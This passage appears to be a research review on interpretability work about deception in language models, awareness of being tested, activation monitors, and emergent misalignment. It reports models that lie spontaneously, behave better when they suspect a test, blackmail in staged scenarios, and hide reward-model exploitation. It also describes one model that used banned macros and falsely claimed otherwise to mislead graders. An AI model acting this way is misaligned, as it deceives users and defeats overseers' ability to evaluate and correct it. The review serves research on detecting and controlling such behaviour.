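*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) studied deception by models that were not asked to deceive. It tested four open models that write out their reasoning before answering, in five situations that reward deception, including a card game with bluffing, a car sale with hidden defects and a negotiation over a job offer. The researchers knew the full facts of each situation, so they could label deception by fixed rules. These rules were sometimes crude. For example, a model acting as a guide through a maze counted as deceptive if it recommended anything but the shortest route, even by mistake.

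To find when a model commits to deceiving, the researchers cut off its reasoning after different sentences, generated 50 continuations from each point, and measured the share that ended in deception. A sentence counted as a commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16–58% of deceptive responses contained such a sentence, on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning.

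The researchers then looked for attention heads that support the commitment. For each deceptive sentence, they took an honest sentence the model had written from the same starting point. They copied the activations of a few heads from the honest sentence into the run on the deceptive one, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They chose the heads using only the card game, and ended up with 8 to 128 heads per model, or 0.8–8.3% of the total.

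In the card game, this reduced the typical probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 45.5–75.4%, depending on the model. Doing the same to these heads in the other four situations reduced it by 30.7–77.3%. With random sets of the same number of heads, the reduction was usually less than 15%, though it was about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. This is the best evidence here that a small part of a network can influence several kinds of deception, because the other four situations weren't used to choose the heads.

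However, the measure covers only one wording of the lie. Halving the probability of every token makes a particular 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model can still tell the same lie in other words. The copied activations also carry the content of a specific honest sentence. Copying activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had a weaker effect, so the source matters, but a closer control would have been a different lie told at the same point.

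Merrill and Srivastava also tested how steering affected what one model, R1-Distill Qwen-7B, went on to do. They computed a direction from honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads and applied it for 50 tokens, starting just before the commitment. Steering reduced the rate of deception in all five situations, but only from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The researchers point out that the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped.

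### Why detection and control come apart

The best place to detect deception in a model may not be the best place to change it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared detecting and changing deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, while others only gave it a motive, such as avoiding a fine for a safety failure. When the deception was spontaneous, meaning the model had only a motive, a probe on the response tokens had a balanced accuracy of 0.93, but a probe on the last token of the prompt scored only 0.53, close to chance.

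Steering showed the opposite pattern. Luikham derived directions from both places and subtracted them while the model responded to the spontaneous prompts. Another model then rated how much each response left out, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Direction subtracted | Omission score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.7 |
| Spontaneous deception, last prompt token | 14.0 |
| Instructed deception, last prompt token | 17.4 |
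| Instructed deception, response tokens | 26.3 |
| Spontaneous deception, response tokens | 55.2 |
| Six random directions | 44.7–59.9 |

The direction for spontaneous deception taken from the response tokens, where the probes worked best, did no better than a random direction. The directions taken from the last prompt token worked well on omissions. They also made the model honest in 86–97% of the scenarios where it had originally invented something, compared with an average of 35% for random directions.

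The comparison is not exact, because Luikham's best probes read layer 35, while the steering acted on layers 19 to 32. The probes were also trained classifiers, while the steering directions were differences of means. Steering with some directions from the response tokens did reduce deception, so being able to detect deception well does not rule out being able to control it.

A direction can detect a lie without controlling it because the activations of a response reflect the words already written. A probe can use that information, but changing it may come too late to affect whether the model lies. Even within a single activation, a direction can detect lies but have little effect on later layers. Suppose two numbers, x and y, are both 0 in honest answers, but in lies x is 5 and y is 1. Later layers compute 0.1x + 2y, and the model lies if the total is above 1. A probe that reads x is always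 right, but setting x to zero only lowers the total from 2.5 to 2, so the model still lies. Setting y to zero instead lowers the total to 0.5, which stops the lie.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction perfectly separated made-up names from real ones, but steering along it made the model invent more facts, because a mechanism that copies the name into the answer outweighed the signal that the name was unfamiliar. Across four models, this detection direction had an overlap of 0.12–0.20 with the direction that made the model refuse to answer, so the two were about 80 degrees apart. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%. This rotation increases the overlap to 0.37–0.45, so a push of the same strength moves the model two to three times as far towards refusing.

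The reverse case, where editing a location changes deception but a probe there barely detects it, seems stranger. Merrill and Srivastava's results suggest an explanation. In their experiments, the same beginning could lead to an honest or a deceptive ending, and the outcome was often settled late. It may still be open at the end of the prompt, so a probe there has little to detect, but an edit can still change the odds of deception.

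A direction can be useful for steering even if it barely separates individual cases. Luikham's probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.604, the value two bell curves give when their averages are about 0.37 standard deviations apart. That gap is far too small to classify one prompt reliably, but averaging over many prompts can still reveal its direction. Steering can then push activations much further along that direction than they normally vary.

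### Self-repair

An intervention can also remove the right component and still appear to fail, because later components partly make up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single run, without any change to the weights.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described an early example in models recalling facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It occurred for many heads in the later layers but was incomplete, so removing a head still changed the output slightly.

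*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 small, using the same sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads help the model write "Mary", and its score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as you would expect from their individual effects.

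Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring the effect of removing each component, first from the intact model and then after removing the main heads. Removing a backup has a much larger effect the second time. Ranking components by this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, so the backups compensate for particular heads rather than for damage in general. The method also found useful additions to circuits in eight other models.

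It is less clear that backups switch on in response to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present in the intact model. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this core signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much 81 later components, such as single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

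contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core signal, and γ is a fixed number for each component. In 52 of the 68 components, γ was negative, which means they work against the core. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights.

Suppose the core adds 4 to the margin for the right verdict, a counterweight subtracts 1, and everything else adds 2, for a total of 5. Removing the core's signal also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the total falls to 2. The margin drops by 3 instead of 4, which looks like a repair even though no other component has switched on.

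The same equation can describe a backup that seems dormant. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes nothing when λ = 1 but adds 1 when λ = 0. Gong's method would flag it as a backup, even though its response to the core never changed. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Across the four larger models, the size of γ correlated with how strongly the weights connected a component to the core (rank correlation 0.73), so an engineer might be able to predict some of the compensation before removing anything.

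None of these experiments ablated deception. Llama may have kept lying in the slug game because of self-repair, but wrong labels would produce the same result, and DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test for self-repair.

### Ablation followed by retraining

Self-repair ends when researchers restore the missing component. Relearning is different because it takes further training and changes the weights. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, combined ablation with retraining to test whether deception is localized in DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million weights. Deception here meant giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one. GPT-4 supplied 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements. Each of the ten cycles had four steps:

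1. Score SAE features in two MLP layers by how strongly they are associated with the deceptive statements.
2. Delete up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, as long as perplexity stays below a limit.
3. Train the model on the deceptive statements alone for five passes.
4. Measure deception and perplexity again.

The deception score fell after each deletion and recovered during the training. Over the ten cycles, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that the results are consistent with deception being distributed and entangled with the model's other abilities.

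But deception could have returned even if it had originally been in one place. The score recovered while the model was training on deceptive statements, which would probably teach it to produce them. Han's mice also learned to fear the tone again after losing the few neurons that the first memory had depended on.

The rise in perplexity is equally hard to interpret. Most of it occurred during the retraining, and repeated training on 1,000 false statements could make a small model worse at ordinary text even without ablation. To separate the causes, Kapelko needed runs with retraining but no ablation, and others with random features ablated. Kapelko acknowledges that the random-feature control is missing.

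The deleted features may also have had little to do with deception. The score divides a feature's highest activation on deceptive statements by its average activation on truthful ones, which favours features that rarely fire. A feature that fires at strength 5 on 1% of the statements in both sets scores 5/0.05 = 100, even though it does not distinguish between them. A feature that fires at 5 on every deceptive statement and at 1 on every truthful one scores only 5. The fall after each deletion is also partly automatic, because the calculation sets deleted features' activity to zero.

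The experiment is more informative about how long an SAE stays valid. Kapelko first tried to block the same features in every cycle, but perplexity rose as high as 120 after the first round of retraining, probably because training had changed the model's activations so much that the old features no longer matched them. An engineer who suppresses a feature in a deployed model may therefore have to find it again and repeat the safety tests whenever the model is trained further.

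## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users, so evaluators most want to suppress the concept "this is a test" and see how the model behaves without it. This is a more limited use of suppression than stopping a deployed model from lying. The edit only has to last for the test, and it can damage unrelated abilities as long as the damage does not affect the behaviour being tested.

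Many safety tests use staged scenarios. In one from Anthropic, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude blackmails the engineer. If Claude holds back only because the scenario looks contrived, its restraint is poor evidence of what it would do in a real company.

A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single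 task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Even the 34% could be too low. Suppose that without the added line, Fable already suspects a test in 40% of runs, and that it cheats in 7% of those, the same rate as when it is told outright that it is being tested. To reach 34% overall, it would have to cheat in 52% of the remaining runs. An evaluator who could remove the suspicion would then measure 52%.

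### Why silence is weak evidence

The easiest way to look for test awareness is to read what the model writes, since some models remark that a scenario looks like a test. But a model can also represent a test internally without mentioning it. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, the report released with the model, Anthropic declines to give full results for three staged scenarios, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Haiku had often said that it was being tested, and the scenarios were so alike that Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it did not say so.

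Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can solve difficult problems this way can presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it. Evaluators therefore look for the concept of being tested in the model's activations.

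### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Its researchers compared versions of the model from different stages of training to find SAE features that had become more active on staged safety tests. These included features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", according to the Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. They were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

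The researchers then suppressed such features by steering. Sonnet mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests rose from 0% to roughly 8% after steering subtracted a direction for test awareness.

The essay concludes that Sonnet had been choosing the most ethical action to pass the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* is more cautious. It concludes that Sonnet increasingly recognised tests as training went on, and that this influenced some of its behaviour even when it did not mention being tested. It adds that this does not require strategic deception, because noticing a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Sonnet also behaved at least as well as the earlier Claude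 Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in every attempt to suppress this awareness, and usually better, so test awareness does not account for all of its improvement.

It is also unclear how much of the 8% comes from removing awareness of the test. A feature for fake or suspicious content could help a model notice ordinary scams as well as staged evaluations. Suppressing it might make the model more gullible, which could increase misbehaviour even if the model still recognised the test. A feature for AI safety might also encode part of the model's idea of how it should behave.

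Steering along random directions can show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in general, which was considerable in Luikham's experiments on deception. But it can't rule out that the effect comes from making the model more gullible. To rule that out, an evaluator would need to suppress suspicion of scams without suppressing suspicion of tests.

The features predicted individual runs poorly. Anthropic averaged each feature's activity over the text, added up the averages, and used the total to classify runs of staged tests. This score only weakly separated runs where Sonnet mentioned a test from runs where it didn't. Within the second group, it only weakly separated good behaviour from bad. The results were even weaker when the score used only the prompt, though that version is more informative because the features can't be reacting to anything Sonnet has already written.

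Steering a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the feature's strength predicts that behaviour poorly. Suppose the strength is between 9 and 11 in every run, and the model behaves well whenever it is above 5. The differences between runs then don't affect behaviour, but suppressing the feature to zero changes behaviour in every run. A staged scenario that looks artificial every time could produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that the chosen features capture only a small part of what the model uses to recognise a test.

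### A direction taken before the training

The labels of SAE features may only roughly match the concept of a test. A contrastive direction instead starts from the concept, by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that say it is being tested and on matching prompts that do not. The direction can still include anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as their formality.

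Hua, Qin and colleagues used a contrastive direction in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026). They built a model organism whose behaviour depended on whether it thought it was being evaluated. They first trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means an evaluation. (Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles.) They then trained it further to write type hints in evaluation settings.

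After training, the model wrote type hints more often when it seemed to be under evaluation. Steering made it behave as if deployed even when the evaluation cue was present. The researchers computed the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so it could not have depended on examples of the new behaviour.

This is good evidence that a direction can survive further training, unlike the features in Kapelko's ablation experiment. It also suggests that the training connected a new habit to a concept the model already had. The documents may have encouraged that connection by describing the habit in terms of evaluation. A model that learned to behave well in tests through rewards alone might rely on narrower cues, such as the typical wording of a staged email, and a general direction for "evaluation" could miss those.

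### Turning an activation into text

With both SAE features and contrastive directions, evaluators have to choose which directions count as test awareness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training has three steps:

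1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller.

The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report how much of the variation in activations survives the round trip:

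share explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The error measure does not require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. When the step was included, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information must be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

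The descriptions still contain many errors. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing in isolation. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's internal processing.

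A description can also leave out a concept. If the concept accounts for 1% of the variation in activations, omitting it lowers the share explained by only about 0.01, so training only weakly rewards the verbaliser for mentioning it. A weak internal representation of being tested could affect a model's behaviour and still be missing from the description.

### How much awareness goes unspoken

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model had never mentioned a test in writing.

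Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the NLA found signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It was 4% in Anthropic's own coding sessions, but that was only two of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

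A response counts as aware if any of 50 descriptions refers to a test, so these percentages depend on the number of tokens read and do not measure how often the model believes it is being tested. The 26% for SWE-bench could mean that Opus represents the test throughout a quarter of its responses, or that every response contains signs of the test but in only 0.6% of its tokens (1 − 0.994^50 ≈ 0.26). Reading more tokens would raise the figure only in the second case.

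In the blackmail test, Opus mentioned its suspicions in writing more often than the NLA detected them. These remarks took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long. If 20 out of 4,000 tokens reveal awareness, a random sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including any of them. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark contained no mention of a test, so sampling is not the whole explanation. Either the concept is present at only a few tokens in the layer the NLA reads, or the verbaliser leaves it out.

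The researchers could not observe what Opus believed, so they changed things that should affect its beliefs. On eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to resemble real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

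They also steered Opus by adding a contrastive direction at every layer. On six evaluations, steering towards "this is a test" raised the measured awareness, and steering away from it lowered it. The model showed enough awareness to suppress on only three of nine further evaluations. On those three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the NLA's measure and the model's written remarks about being tested. Because the edit covered every layer, it does not show where in the network the awareness arises.

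The fall in written remarks is the more convincing result, because if the NLA reads activations that still contain the added direction, it may only be describing what the researchers put there. The rewritten prompts raise a different doubt. The activation encodes the recognisable format of a benchmark question, and the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, might infer "this is a benchmark" from that format. More realistic prompts would remove that clue whether or not Opus had drawn the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbaliser, which receives only one activation, is less prone to such inferences than a model given the whole conversation, but they have not shown this.

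The descriptions also suggest that "test awareness" covers more than one thing. On the blackmail test, one mentioned "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", while on SWE-bench some named the benchmark. A model that suspects a trap has a reason to behave differently, but one that recognises a coding benchmark may not. A single awareness score doesn't distinguish the two, and a direction that suppresses one may leave the other intact.

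### Choosing a layer instead of a feature

Because an NLA describes a whole activation, it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. An SAE can describe activations only in terms of the features it has learned, and it may have none for a rare concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the models that score responses during training. This version had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and had learned to conceal the reason for them.

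An AI agent had to find that reason without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA and the SAE were both trained only on general text, so the NLA's advantage did not come from examples of the flaw. But the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model and may have inherited some of that model's knowledge.

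The researchers still had to choose a layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network. Another NLA, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, described particular habits but never the reward models behind them. An evaluator who used only the later layer could have concluded that the model did not represent its motive.

Researchers can also use NLAs to edit a model's activations. In one experiment, they asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of a single token, the bracket that closed the line of code, and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at that token.

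Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or with a random direction added instead. Since the edit did not involve odd numbers, it probably changed how Opus represented the reward rather than directly promoting an answer. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the experiment concerned a reward rather than awareness of being tested. But the edit passes the test of addition at one token and one layer, with a control. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time, perhaps because the plan was spread over several tokens or mattered more at another layer.

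### From audits to monitors

Anthropic also uses these tools to examine what models do during training. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had been told not to use macros (shortcuts that generate code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain why, but the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. A reader could have spotted the false statement without an NLA, but the description added a possible motive, which needs separate confirmation.

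In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

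If the judge is right, awareness influenced the model's behaviour in more than two-fifths of these transcripts. But the judge only interprets readings and does not change anything in the model. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how behaviour would differ without the awareness, or even whether it would be better or worse. Steering could provide such an estimate, as could the added line in peralice's experiment. That experiment is relevant here because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

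Greater awareness of being tested does not always change a model's behaviour much. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Test awareness in this model therefore seems easier to detect than to link to its behaviour.

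In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs to require too much computation for large-scale monitoring, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. By December, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, according to Lindsey. They can catch problems that don't show in a model's output, and they help investigators work out why a model misbehaved. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

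An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a second check. Suppose one monitor reads a model's output and catches 90 of every 100 incidents, and another reads its activations and catches 30% of incidents of any kind. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second monitor catches 3 of the 10 incidents the first one misses, for a total of 93. If models reveal less in writing and the first monitor catches only 50, the second catches 15 of the rest, and both miss the other 35.

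## Broad misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault can make it misbehave in unrelated settings. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

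That contrast suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that writes such code. If the model represents what it learned as a single direction, an engineer could monitor or block that direction during every fine-tuning run. Researchers can also compare the misaligned model with a nearly identical copy from before the fine-tuning, an advantage they lack when studying deception or refusal.

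### Features for a misaligned persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and then searched it in three steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that can elicit misbehaviour, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
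2. Add each feature to the original model and see how misaligned it becomes, while at most 10% of its answers are incoherent.
3. Subtract the feature from the misaligned models and see whether they recover.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models trained on insecure code and on bad advice in several fields.

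The feature also helped detect misalignment: the change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly expected, since the researchers had picked features that became more active in misaligned models. A better test used training sets that mixed good and bad examples. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This monitor compares two versions of a model, so a company could use it to detect that a fine-tune has gone wrong, but the result does not show that it can flag individual bad answers.

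The misalignment looks less localized when the other nine features are considered. Six of them relate at least loosely to sarcasm, and the features differ in their effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned. In an aligned Gemma 3 27B model, a single feature that responds to jailbreaks asking for an "evil" assistant raised the misalignment rate to 62%. Subtracting one feature from misaligned Gemma 2 9B models lowered the rate to about 1%.

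Again, several features caused misalignment, though only a fifth of the roughly 30 candidates per model did so. The three strongest in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misbehaviour on the same prompt, from dreams of world domination to rigid views about gender. The rise in a feature's activity did not predict how well it steered the model, and its ability to cause misalignment did not predict its ability to suppress it. The feature whose activity rose most, or the one that caused the most misalignment when added, could therefore be the wrong one to remove.

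### Whether different bad data lead to the same direction

Researchers can find such a direction without an SAE. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) used differences of means to find directions in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The directions were very similar, with overlaps mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. Nadaf later compared three published models of this kind with the original model, Qwen2.5-14B. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of a similar kind.

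Directions with an overlap of 0.8 can still differ. If each direction combines a shared core with a separate part of its own, as the refusal directions may do, the separate part is about 0.45 times as long as the whole direction. This could be enough to make each model misbehave in its own way.

The models may also share components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three models from Qwen2.5-3B on the same kinds of advice and ranked 368 attention heads in each by how far they moved activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. With random rankings, the expected number would be about 0.001. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

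| Training data | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. But the test used only nine prompts, and some misalignment remained, which must have another source. The researchers also computed every direction from answers written by the medical model, which may have made the three rankings more similar.

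All three datasets consist of requests for advice followed by bad answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shared direction depends on this format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average overlap of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had almost none (−0.04). In a Qwen model, the medical direction had an overlap of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When the researchers rewrote the same tastes as Python functions, the overlap fell to −0.12.

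The choice of direction also mattered for removal. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The comparison did not test removing a random direction, so the rise may reflect general disturbance to the model. Even so, the rise is a serious problem for any plan to find the direction once and reuse it for every fine-tune.

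Code and advice do seem to have something in common before any fine-tuning. Nadaf had an ordinary Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four fields, including code. Pairs of fields scored 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. So a model can have a fairly general concept of a reckless speaker even if directions extracted after fine-tuning differ. Those directions also reflect the style and format of the answers, which may outweigh the concept in code-trained models.

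Li and colleagues also question whether the model takes on a whole new persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the misaligned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. A general persona could fit this result only if it depended at least partly on context.

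### Persona vectors and training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more general method, which finds a direction in a model's activations for a character trait, such as being evil. They call this direction a persona vector. An automated process starts from a description of the trait, prompts the model to show the trait or its opposite, and takes the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. Other researchers have used similar directions to detect lies.

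*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two ways to monitor fine-tuning with persona vectors. Engineers can measure how far the model shifts along a vector during training, which correlates strongly with how much it then shows the trait. They can also project a dataset onto the vector before training and flag data that would push the model towards the trait. Checking the data this way is useful because harmful data can look harmless. Chen and colleagues found that even training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to evil.

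*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that for some traits the standard procedure yields no usable direction, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover one.

Persona vectors can also prevent a shift if engineers add the unwanted vector while the model trains and stop adding it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the model's score along the "evil" direction starts at zero, and the model fits the bad data best when that score is 3.

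| Intervention during training | What the weights learn to add | Score once the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Add 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, subtracting the vector during training as a defence makes the final model worse. Nadaf cites a similar result from a real model with 7 billion weights. When Drake and Eberstadt steered it away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They too suggest that training compensated for the subtraction, though the experiment had only one run per condition.

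### Removing a direction while the model learns

Concept ablation during fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this compensation by ablating the unwanted direction at every training step. Moving an activation along that direction then doesn't change what later layers receive, so strengthening the direction at that point in the network cannot help the model fit the data. The model has to learn to fit the data in some other way. Engineers switch the ablation off when training ends.

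*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B. The method requires an SAE for each model and people to interpret the SAE's features. Another way to find the directions is to compare the original model with a fine-tuned one, but this means producing a misaligned model first.

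Nadaf avoided that step by using the subspace from the reckless and careful speakers, which came from the model before fine-tuning. The direction that Hua and colleagues used against test awareness also came from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. Without intervention, 27.7% of answers were misaligned after training. When the subspace was removed throughout training, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and at least 98% of them remained coherent. The subspace therefore passes both the removal and addition tests in this one model.

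Erasing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model worked much less well, removing only 36% of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). Three edits to the finished weights did not remove the tendency either. After one of them, Nadaf extracted the subspace again and found about 97% of it inside the space that the edit was meant to clear. All three edits used the same basis, so a different choice of weights might work better.

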